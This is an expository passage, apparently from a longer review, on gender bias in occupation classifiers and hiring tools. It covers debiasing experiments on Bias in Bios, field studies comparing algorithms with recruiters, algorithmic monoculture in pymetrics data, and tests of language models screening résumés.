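Upstream bias here means how strongly BERT prefers "she" to "he" in sentences such as "she works as a surgeon", after allowing for how common each pronoun is. Women's share of the biographies had a larger effect than upstream bias. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of models, because the two variables overlap. Baksi and colleagues chose upstream measures because they correlate with real employment statistics, and women's share reflects the same workforce.

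Baksi and colleagues also varied the biographies. When they discarded some so that each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, the pretrained model's bias did not change, although they write in their abstract that even slight changes of this kind have a significant effect. Deleting the 75 words whose vectors were closest to "he" or "she" reduced pretrained BERT's bias in every occupation. This is the main difference from Steed and colleagues' results, and it suggests that the words in the biographies affect bias more than the numbers of men and women do. Baksi and colleagues do not report how much the deletion reduced accuracy.

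Both papers studied fine-tuned classifiers. Developers now often skip fine-tuning and describe the task to a language model in a prompt, which leaves no second dataset to override what the model learned in pretraining. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found at least a moderate correlation between the biases of Meta's pretrained Llama 3 8B and its biases when prompted, and no debiasing prompt consistently removed the correlation. The tests used questions about people and ambiguous pronouns instead of biographies, but the results are still a reason not to apply the 2022 conclusion to prompted models.

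### The professor and nurse experiment

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a worst-case training set from only the male professors and female nurses in Bias in Bios, so a classifier could fit every label by learning gender alone. LEACE would be useless here, because erasing gender from these biographies would also erase whatever a linear classifier could learn about occupation.

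The classifier was a linear predictor fitted to the internal vectors of Pythia-70M, a small language model made for research. On test data with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, it got the occupation right 61.9% of the time, while 87.4% of its answers matched the person's gender ("professor" for men, "nurse" for women). In the worst of the four combinations of gender and occupation, only 24.4% of its answers were correct.

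To find out what the classifier was using, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, programs that rewrite a model's internal vector x as a sum of features:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that feature in the text, b is a constant and ε is the remaining error. Training keeps most of the fs at zero, which makes a feature more likely to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as female pronouns or hospital vocabulary.

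The debiasing method, SHIFT, estimates how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's output. A person then looks at the texts in which the most influential features are active, decides which features have nothing to do with the occupation, and sets those to zero. The developer can then retrain the classifier on the same one-sided data with those features still at zero.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answers matching gender | Correct in the worst group |
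|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Gender features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Gender features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, the method almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Accuracy rose because gender did not help predict occupation in the test data. In the full dataset gender does help, so removing it is more likely to lower accuracy.

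A later replication, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, showed that much simpler methods work as well. Marks and colleagues had switched off 55 features. Switching off only the 10 in the embedding layer, which represent individual words, gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group. The other 45 alone gave 84% and 58.5%. The replication then dispensed with autoencoders, deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the one-sided training data and fitted a new classifier to an earlier layer of the model. It was 93.7% accurate, and 89.2% in the worst group. (At the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, accuracy was 86.5%.)

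The same scrubbing left large gaps in the original study. It succeeds here because professors and nurses describe their work in very different words, so a classifier can easily learn the occupations without pronouns. Surgeons and physicians are much harder to separate. The experiment shows that a person can find and remove an unwanted signal without balanced data, but it does not show that this method is better than deleting words.

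Autoencoders also miss some of what a model computes. In Pythia-70M, the missed part, ε, accounted for 1–15% of the variation in the vectors, and switching off features cannot remove any gender information in ε. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) traced the features of the same kind of classifier with a general autoencoder and with one specialised in rare concepts, but still had to include error terms among the causes of the classifier's output.

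Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, later applied the approach to a larger model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, with a different aim. By switching off features, they reduced the model's race and gender stereotypes about professions without making it worse at recognising demographic groups from names. They chose these features by their effect on the output, although choosing by correlation worked better for stereotypes about education. These results suggest that a model can keep the gender information that INLP and LEACE try to delete, but rely on it less when predicting an occupation.

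### Debiasing scores for Llama

In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Lin, Li and colleagues prompted the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-3.1 to name people's occupations, using a reduced version of Bias in Bios. Without debiasing, the model was right 72.44% of the time. Its average TPR gap was 6.05 points but its RMS gap was 28.50, so some occupations must have had very large gaps that mostly cancelled out in the average.

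| Method | Accuracy | Average gap | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44% | 6.05 | 28.50 |
| Prompt to be fair | 73.72% | 7.30 | 28.85 |
| Prompt to identify invalid assumptions first | 76.46% | 5.54 | 25.87 |
| Prompt based on a causal model of bias | 77.11% | 5.72 | 30.41 |
| Forward attribution | 73.35% | 5.86 | 26.43 |
| Backward attribution | 71.21% | 1.39 | 6.53 |

The prompts improved accuracy but barely changed the RMS gap, and two of them increased it. The causal prompt slightly lowered the average gap but raised the RMS gap, so a developer who checked only the average would have wrongly concluded that the prompt helped.

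Lin and colleagues designed the two attribution methods, which change the model itself. Backward attribution compares the probabilities the model gives to stereotyped words in pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender they mention. It then estimates how much each input to the model's final layer contributes to the difference, and fixes the largest contributors at a constant value. Forward attribution works from the stereotyped word to the gender, and targets the inputs that most increase the model's confidence about whether a "nurturing" person, for example, is a man or a woman.

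Backward attribution cut the RMS gap by more than three quarters and lowered overall accuracy by 1.2 points. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 71.6% for men but fell from 76.4% to 70.6% for women. On the smaller Llama-3.2, the same method reduced the RMS gap from 25.61 to 10.48 and raised accuracy from 71.47% to 75.00%, so a loss of accuracy is not inevitable. This improvement is much larger than any other in the table and needs to be replicated on the full dataset.

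Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much a developer values fairness. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, express this as a formula for choosing between models:

utility = accuracy − λ × gap − cost of using the model

Here λ is the number of points of accuracy the developer would give up to reduce the gap by one point. With the RMS gap in the formula and equal running costs, backward attribution on Llama-3.1 is worthwhile if λ is above 0.06, since it lowers accuracy by 1.23 points and the gap by 21.97. LEACE on BERT lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and the gap by 1.7, so it is worthwhile only if λ is above about 0.12. LEACE loses less accuracy in total but more for each point of gap reduction. The formula does not account for which people are classified less accurately.

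### Training on synthetic biographies

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and this can undo progress on bias. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin tested this with Bias in Bios in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, on 27,752 real biographies, with the same number from each occupation. The model then wrote new biographies by continuing the openings of real ones. The researchers trained it on these new biographies, had it write another set, and continued for five rounds.

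After each round, they had the model choose between the correct occupation and a similar one, such as nurse and physician, for real biographies it had not seen. Their bias score, calculated from the squared TPR gaps, had already risen from 10.3 to 13.2 during training on the real biographies. It reached 20.4 after four rounds of synthetic text, then fell to 19.4 after five. Accuracy fell only from 80.1% to 77.4%.

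Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the model visibly deteriorates. In the first round, the bias score rose to 15.8 while the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed, which supports this conclusion. By the fifth round, however, the MMLU score had dropped from 42.1% to 32.1%. They also report that the model became better at predicting text, but they measured this on each round's training data, which the model itself had largely generated.

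Bias did not grow steadily in every version of the experiment. When the model wrote biographies from three complete examples instead of continuing real openings, the bias score peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model scored 24.6% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve, so the lower bias score was hardly an improvement.

In another version, each round of training started afresh instead of continuing with the previous round's model. The bias score still rose from 13.2 to between 14.2 and 19.7, so the synthetic text could increase bias without repeated training of the same model. This agrees with the earlier finding that fine-tuning data strongly affects a classifier's bias. A developer who enlarges a small dataset with generated biographies could widen the gaps that the methods above are meant to close.

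## Hiring algorithms in real use compared with human recruiters

Most research on debiasing compares a classifier with an earlier version of itself. An employer deciding whether to use one needs to compare it with the recruiters who would otherwise read the applications, since they also treat men and women differently. Weisshaar, Chavez and Hutt sent more than 11,000 fictitious résumés to companies advertising for software engineers in 40 US metropolitan areas. The Carolina Population Center reports that employers preferred white men to white women and to Black applicants of either gender for junior jobs.

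Only a few studies have compared algorithms with recruiters on real applicants. In most of those that report on gender, women did better when an algorithm was involved, but for reasons that would not apply to every employer.

### Learning from inconsistent recruiters

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand of its past applications, each labeled by whether the applicant had received a job offer. Applicants whom recruiters had never interviewed counted as failures, just like those who had failed the interview, so the labels mixed recruiters' preferences with applicants' ability.

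The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company chose half of these at random and automatically gave them interviews. The other half went through the usual screening by recruiters. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

Recruiters would have interviewed about half of the algorithm's choices anyway, and about a fifth withdrew. The remaining 30% got an interview only because of the algorithm. Of these, 37% passed. They were 14% more likely to receive an offer than applicants whom both the algorithm and the recruiters would have chosen, and 18% more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by how much code they added and deleted. These figures imply that only about 120 people got an interview because of the algorithm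 and about 40 of them took a job, so the productivity estimate is much less certain than the size of the applicant pool suggests.

Cowgill lists women among the groups that gained, along with applicants from less prestigious colleges and those without a referral. But the 2020 draft gives no figures for women, and its section on differences between groups has a heading but no text.

Cowgill attributes the results to recruiters being both biased and inconsistent. A recruiter who usually rejects a certain kind of applicant may accept one on a good day, or a colleague with different tastes may do so. Each exception is an accidental experiment that shows how such applicants perform in interviews. If they perform well enough, the algorithm learns to select them consistently.

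The model behind this explanation is simple. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between a woman and a man for one interview, and picks the woman with probability q. She would pass with probability p(w), and he would pass with probability p(m). Since everyone who isn't interviewed counts as a failure, the success rates in the training data are:

women's score = q × p(w)

men's score = (1 − q) × p(m)

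The algorithm always picks the group with the higher score. It therefore picks women if q is greater than p(m) / [p(w) + p(m)]. Three invented cases show what can happen:

| Woman would pass | Man would pass | Recruiters pick the woman | Women's score | Men's score | Algorithm picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | the woman |
| 60% | 30% | 25% of the time | 15% | 22.5% | the man |
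| 50% | 50% | 45% of the time | 22.5% | 27.5% | the man |

In the first case, the algorithm overcomes the recruiters' bias, and the share of interviews that candidates pass rises from 42% to 60%. In the second, recruiters pick women too rarely for women's better performance to show in the data. The algorithm stops picking even the few women the recruiters chose, and the pass rate falls from 37.5% to 30%. If recruiters never picked women, the algorithm would copy them.

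The third case lies outside Cowgill's model, which assumes that the candidates recruiters tend to reject are the better ones. If men and women are equally good, the threshold is 50%, so any preference for men, however inconsistent, makes the algorithm pick men every time. The employer loses nothing, since the pass rate stays at 50%, but women go from 45% of interviews to none. Real algorithms use many features besides gender, and Cowgill's did not generally have demographic data, so the effect would be less extreme. Still, the mechanism helps groups that recruiters underrate by a wide margin more than groups they underrate slightly.

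### When inconsistency is not enough

Cowgill warns that bias about race or gender may be "too entrenched and consistent for algorithms to learn their way out." An algorithm can learn to correct recruiters' bias only if they apply it inconsistently, and the inconsistency has to come from chance. If recruiters interview only the few women who have exceptional references, and the references are missing from the data, the algorithm will misjudge other women.

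Bias among interviewers is a separate problem. If interviewers mark women down, the label is wrong, and beyond a certain level of that bias, no amount of inconsistency among recruiters can correct it.

The model also predicts that an algorithm that closely reproduces past decisions probably had little chance to improve on them. The admissions program at St George's fits this description. A company that picks the algorithm that best fits its hiring history may therefore pick the one that best preserves its biases.

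In Cowgill's experiment, the algorithm's weight on a feature and its effect on applicants with that feature often had opposite signs. An algorithm can penalise a feature and still help applicants who have it, if recruiters penalise it more. For example, if recruiters halve the chances of applicants whose résumés mention a women's club, and an algorithm reduces them by a tenth, these applicants are better off with the algorithm. Nobody has published a comparison between Amazon's models and its recruiters, so it is not known which of them treated women worse, even though the models penalised the word "women's".

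### Interviewing people to learn about them

An employer can also explore deliberately instead of relying on recruiters' inconsistency. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested this idea in *Hiring as Exploration*, using 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only a tenth of the interviews led to a hire.

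The researchers trained two algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017 and then let them select from those of 2018 and early 2019. One was a conventional supervised model, a logistic regression that ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × bonus

bonus = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

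Here x is the list of an applicant's characteristics, x̄ is the average list, and V measures how much the characteristics varied among the people already in the training data. Applicants get a large bonus if they differ from the average in ways that were rare among those people.

In an invented example where degree subject is the only characteristic, a company has hired 10% of the 2,000 economics graduates it interviewed and 9% of the 50 theatre graduates. The supervised model ranks the economists higher. The exploring algorithm selects more theatre graduates for interview because the estimate for them is so uncertain that their true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, compared with 11.3% for the economists. If their rate is still 9% after 1,000 interviews, their upper limit drops to 10.8% and the algorithm no longer favours them. If their rate turns out to be 14%, the algorithm continues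 to select them because they are hired more often than the economists. The supervised model might never select enough theatre graduates to reveal that higher rate.

| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected applicants eventually hired (estimate) | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black and Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms also selected a larger share of women than the recruiters did, and the share of women still rose when the researchers removed gender, race and ethnicity from the data. The exploring model selected fewer women than the supervised one, though. It gives exploration bonuses to unusual applicants, and women were not especially unusual because they made up a third of the applicants. Li told HR Dive that the men varied more in education, geography and race, and so received higher bonuses on average.

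The training data helps explain why even the supervised model did not disadvantage women. Li and colleagues trained only on people the company had interviewed, whereas Cowgill's algorithm counted applicants who were not interviewed as failures. In the three invented cases above, if the model were trained only on interviewed candidates, women would score 60% in the first two and tie in the third, provided that recruiters had interviewed some women and had not picked them for qualities missing from the data. Li and colleagues note that both common alternatives, predicting whom recruiters will interview and treating uninterviewed applicants as failures, confuse the recruiter's decision with the applicant's quality.

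Recruiters at this company do not seem to have disadvantaged women much, since women made up 33% of applicants and 34% of hires. The researchers ran the algorithms only on old records, not in actual hiring. They estimated how applicants the company had not interviewed would have done from the results of similar applicants it had interviewed. To check these estimates, they used the random assignment of applicants to strict and lenient recruiters. Applicants passed by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those passed by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting qualities missing from the data. The researchers measured quality by whether the company made an offer and the applicant accepted, so any bias among interviewers remains in the measure.

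### Effects on who applies and how people judge them

Software can change a hiring process even when it doesn't make the selection. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci ran two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. In one, telling applicants that AI would assess them narrowed the gap between the shares of men and women who completed their applications. A survey suggested that women expected less bias from AI than from people. In the other, evaluators rated women lower than men, but the difference disappeared when they also saw the applicants' AI scores. The researchers calculated that the tool would produce less gender diversity than a process without AI only if it were substantially biased against women.

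Some kinds of automation put women off, though. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a newer working paper from Monash University, reports a field experiment with more than 3,000 applicants on AI assessment and recorded interviews, in which people answer questions without an interviewer present. The share of applicants who continued fell by more than half, and the drop was largest among women. The AI predicted applicants' later success in the labour market substantially better than recruiters did, but that accuracy does not help applicants who have already dropped out. A comparison of selection rates that counted only the people who finished would miss this loss.

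Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a live interview with a human, a live interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a human. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, so the experiment shows that AI can interview applicants well but doesn't test how fairly it would evaluate them.

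### How pooled results hide disparities

These experiments each covered one employer or a few, whereas commercial vendors screen applicants for many. A vendor can pass an audit of its combined results even if its software disadvantages women in some jobs and men in others. In this invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs:

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
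|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Job B | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

The pooled ratio is perfect, but a woman applying for job A has half a man's chance, and the reverse is true for job B. If A is a well-paid engineering job and B a badly paid clerical one, women also lose more than men.

Pooling can also produce a disparity when no single job has one. Suppose 60% of applicants pass for job C and 20% pass for job D, regardless of gender. If 80 men and 20 women apply for C, and 20 men and 80 women apply for D, then 52 men and 28 women pass in total. The pooled impact ratio is 0.54, although the ratio within each job is 1.

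Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined this problem in data from pymetrics, a company whose software screens applicants through online games. The data covers about 3.4 million people and their 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The games measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. Amazon's early models may have made a similar comparison using words from résumés instead of game results.

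Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, and its own researchers had found no disparity large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the new study, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that she had expected the software to be "an example of best practice".

Pooled across all positions, the software recommended 55.1% of women's applications and 55.7% of men's, an impact ratio of 0.99. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, and counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

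| | Against women | Against men |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 17 (1.75%) | 1 (0.10%) |
| That group's applications to these positions | 4,825 (0.56%) | 194 (0.02%) |
| Extra recommendations if rates had been equal | 1,218 | 49 |

Most of the gender disparities disadvantage women, but they affect about one in 180 of women's applications. Pooling the positions concealed much more disparity by race. The pooled ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants was 0.90, but 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. Most of the press coverage, including Fortune's (2026), was about race.

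Gender matters more in combination with race, which a comparison of all women with all men does not show. When the researchers compared each combination of gender and race with the one the software recommended most often, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women. The figure was 35.4% for Black men and 0.7% for white women.

The study may undercount the affected positions, because about half of the applicants did not state their gender and a real disparity can go undetected in positions with few applicants known to be men or women. It also has no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so it can identify unequal selection rates but not wrong decisions.

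### Is a biased algorithm better than a biased recruiter?

After Reuters reported on Amazon's models, Maude Lavanchy of the Swiss business school IMD argued in *Amazon's sexist hiring algorithm could still be better than a human* that people expect algorithms to be impartial in a way that people rarely are with each other. Lavanchy cited a study of bail decisions projecting that if an algorithm decided whom to jail, crime would fall by 25% and discrimination would also fall. Upturn (2018), a research and advocacy group, was more critical of hiring software but agreed that some of it might improve on the "poor baseline" set by people.

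The experiments give this argument some support in the case of women. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci's calculation is the most direct evidence, because it allows for bias in the tool and still shows a net benefit to women. But these results come from companies that agreed to let researchers examine their hiring, mostly for technical and professional jobs. They do not justify assuming that an untested product at another employer will also benefit women.

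The pymetrics study does not show that hiring algorithms are more biased than human recruiters, either. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) says in its summary of the paper that the tools "increase racial bias", but the researchers had no data on how recruiters at the same employers would have treated the same applicants, so the software could have been more or less biased than those recruiters.

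A stronger reply to Lavanchy is that averages leave out what happens when many employers use the same software. Suppose recruiters at four companies each independently reject half of the suitable women who apply. A suitable woman who applies to all four has a 6% chance of being rejected everywhere. If the companies replace their recruiters with one algorithm that rejects only 40% of suitable women, but always the same ones, the average suitable woman passes 2.4 screens instead of 2, but 40% are rejected everywhere.

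In the pymetrics data, employers shared 42 of the models, but very few people applied to two employers that used the same one. For most repeat applicants, different models scored the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. That figure would have been about 3% if the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, and about 42% if they had always been identical. The researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also lower than the observed figure.

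For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants rejected by every employer was close to what would be expected if the employers decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the fictitious applicants had similar qualifications by design, whereas some real applicants may be poorly suited to every job they try. The researchers did not break down repeated rejection by gender, so the study does not show whether it affects women more than men.

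Repetition also has an advantage, because when a vendor corrects a model, every employer that uses it gets the correction. Software is also easier to examine than recruiters are. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 models, and each applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Several hundred recruiters could not reassess the same people without being influenced by their earlier decisions.

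Keeping a recruiter in charge of the final decision may not restore the separate chances. In Cowgill's experiment, recruiters who did not know the algorithm's choice agreed with it on 60% of the applicants who had not withdrawn, while recruiters who knew it agreed on 85%. The recruiters who knew may have been right to defer, since recruiters' own ratings added nothing to the algorithm's predictions, but people who defer so readily are unlikely to catch many of its errors.

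An algorithm that replaces recruiters also removes the inconsistency in their decisions that made Cowgill's results possible. Once it rejects the same kinds of applicants every time, the company stops learning how they would have done, and the next model has less training data. In the interview with Smith, Bana recommended that employers let a random subset of applicants past the first screen and see how they do. This requires some extra interviews, but it would show an employer whether the women its software rejects are any less suitable than the men it accepts.

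## Language models as résumé screeners, 2023 to 2026

The algorithms in Cowgill's experiment and in the pymetrics data learned from records of an employer's own applicants or staff. A general language model, like those behind ChatGPT, can screen résumés without such records because the employer only has to describe the task in a prompt. In most tests of these models, résumés with women's names have done slightly better than the same résumés with men's names, the opposite of what Dastin's sources reported about Amazon.

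### From a prompt to a decision

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses the simplest kind of test. The prompt gives the model the role of hiring manager and lists the firm, job title, location and date of a real job posting, followed by a candidate's education and work history. The model must answer only "yes" or "no" to whether it would call the candidate for a phone interview. Other researchers ask the model for a score out of ten, or show it several résumés and ask it to pick the best.

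A language model calculates a probability for each word that could come next in its answer. Researchers often set the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model picks among these words, to zero, so that it returns the most probable one. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 52% when a résumé carries a woman's name and 49% when it carries a man's, and "no" is the only alternative. Only the woman gets the interview. If the probabilities were 82% and 79%, both would get it. The name therefore changes the decision only for candidates near the model's threshold, and a stricter prompt can put more or fewer candidates near it.

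The model has no hiring history to copy, so its gender associations must come from its pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, it learns to predict ordinary text, which contains the occupational stereotypes that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in word embeddings. Post-training is meant to make the model helpful and well behaved. Developers typically show it good answers to imitate, then reward it for responses that people or other models rate highly.

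### Embedding models in 2024

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that turn a whole document into a vector instead of answering prompts. They added 120 first names to 554 real résumés, calculated the cosine similarity between each résumé and each of 571 job descriptions, and selected the closest 10% of résumés for each job. They then tested whether men's and women's names were equally common among the selected résumés, once for each model in each of nine occupations, for a total of 27 tests.

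| Names compared | Tests favouring men | Tests favouring women | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All names | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| White names only | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Black names only | 4 | 18 | 5 |

The first row, which people usually cite, is less reliable than it looks. Men's names won more tests overall, yet women's names won more tests within each race. The rows don't strictly contradict each other, because they count wins regardless of size, and the top 10% of all résumés differs from the top 10% within one race. But Wilson and Caliskan attribute the gender differences largely to the models' preference for Black women over Black men, which makes an overall preference for men harder to understand.

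The result also depended on the length of the résumé. When the researchers cut each one to a name and a job title, the share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63% to 85%, and all the increase came from tests that favoured women.

### Chat models favour women

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), first released in May 2025, tested 22 chat models on CVs for 70 professions. Language models wrote the CVs and job descriptions. Each chat model chose the better of two CVs for a job, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and chose again after Rozado swapped the names. The models picked the CV with the woman's name in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions, whereas a model that ignored the names would have picked it half the time.

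All 22 models significantly favoured women. The pooled results also significantly favoured women in every profession except carpenter, where the difference was in the same direction but not significant. The preference was stronger in professions with a higher share of women, with a correlation of 0.48. The models' choices therefore seem to reflect both a general preference for women and an occupational stereotype like the one in word embeddings.

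Gao and colleagues used the yes-or-no prompt instead and showed the models one candidate at a time. They tested 13 models on 48,048 pairs of profiles, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of pairs in which the two profiles got different answers.

| Model | Candidates passed | Women's rate minus men's (points) | Pairs with different answers |
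|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | −1.92 | 5.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | +5.80 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | +1.85 | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | +0.84 | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | +0.41 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | +0.53 | 4.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 45% | +0.03 | 7.8% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 45% | +0.68 | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46% | +2.12 | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | +0.63 | 5.6% |
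| GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | −0.11 | 7.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | +0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | +0.67 | 5.7% |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, significantly favoured men. Of the twelve later models, ten favoured women and two, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant difference.

Most of these gaps are small by the standards of employment law. Claude 3 Haiku passed about 27.9% of women and 22.1% of men, so men's impact ratio was 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. For every other model the ratio was at least 0.95.

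A model with a gap of zero can still change its answer when the name changes. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 7.1% of pairs, but the man's profile passed in about half of those and the woman's in the other half. Gemma-4-31B had a small but significant gap but gave different answers in only 2.3% of pairs, so an applicant who wants the same decision under any name would be better off with Gemma.

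### How far the change over time holds up

Gao and colleagues describe their results as a reversal between generations of models. Their claim about later models has broad support, but their claim about earlier ones rests on GPT-3.5-turbo alone, and other researchers got the opposite result with GPT-3.5. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had ten models score real résumés. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were biased against men in all three industries tested (healthcare, finance and construction).

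Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, also found a preference for women in early models. The paper grew out of a 2024 master's thesis and covers models from 2023 and early 2024, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They paired 120 real résumés with different names or pronouns and asked the models whether to hire the candidate. Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely than men to get a yes. The claim that most models tested since 2024 favour women is therefore safer than the claim that earlier models favoured men.

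Results for individual models also differ between tests. Hoffstedde and colleagues had five models score 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, under 12 pairs of Japanese names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured women in this test, although Gao and colleagues had found no gap for it in their American test. Llama 3.3 70B showed a significant gap in the American test but none in the Japanese one. An employer therefore cannot rely on one study to choose a model that will be fair with different résumés and a different prompt.

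The studies disagree most sharply about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) asked five models to rank a man's résumé against a woman's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave men an average rank of 1.11 and women 1.89, so it put the man first 89% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 63% of the time. In Rozado's study, both models favoured women, as did the other 20 models tested.

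The two designs differ in ways that could explain this. Rozado showed each pair of CVs twice with the names swapped, whereas each FAIRE pair came from two different original résumés, so one could have been better. The FAIRE method as described also doesn't control for the order of the résumés. In Rozado's experiment, the models picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time, a stronger effect than gender's. If the men's résumés usually came first in FAIRE, a similar order effect could have produced a preference for men. The published average ranks for GPT-4o, 1.50 for men and 1.15 for women, also contain an error, because the two ranks in a pair must add up to three.

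*Fairness Is Not Enough* compared scores for the same résumé with and without a name. Adding a man's or a woman's name lowered the score one version of Gemini gave a weak résumé, and raised the score one version of Claude gave a strong one. With a version of DeepSeek, only women's names raised the score. A test that only compares men's names with women's cannot distinguish a bonus for women from a penalty for men, or detect an effect that both share.

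### More offers, lower pay

Gerszberg and colleagues also asked their models how qualified each candidate was and how much to pay them. Women were rated more qualified than men, but all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered them less money. The overall pay gap was under three cents on the dollar. The largest gap was 11 cents, for consulting jobs, from a model by the French company Mistral.

The researchers asked each question separately, so the lower pay was not a response to the higher chance of an offer. They call the result a double standard. One possible but untested explanation is that web text contains much about what men and women earn, and that post-training has changed models' answers about whom to hire more than their answers about salaries. The same model can therefore favour women on one question but not on another, even for the same résumé.

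The wording of the job posting matters too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote 20 adverts with assertive words such as "competitive" and 20 with cooperative words such as "supportive". Six small models then scored how well each job suited candidates who had identical qualifications but were labelled male or female.

| Advert | Women's average score | Men's average score |
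|---|---|---|
| Assertive wording | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| Cooperative wording | 7.53 | 7.11 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that assertive wording in job adverts penalises women, because the wording significantly affected women's scores but not men's. Yet women scored only 0.13 points below men on the assertive adverts and 0.42 above them on the cooperative ones, so on average these models also slightly favoured women.

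The models may have been matching women to care work, as Rozado's correlation would suggest, instead of reacting to the adverts' wording. The assertive adverts were for jobs such as regional director and the cooperative ones for jobs such as patient care coordinator. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the job titles, but the adverts still described different jobs.

### Does post-training overcorrect?

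The most common explanation for the preference for women is that pretraining teaches models to favour men and post-training overcorrects. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which offers this as a hypothesis, detected 22 gender biases in six models across three tasks, all favouring women. This agreement among models from different companies suggests a common cause, but that cause could be similar training text or similar post-training. The study therefore proposes comparing the same model before and after post-training.

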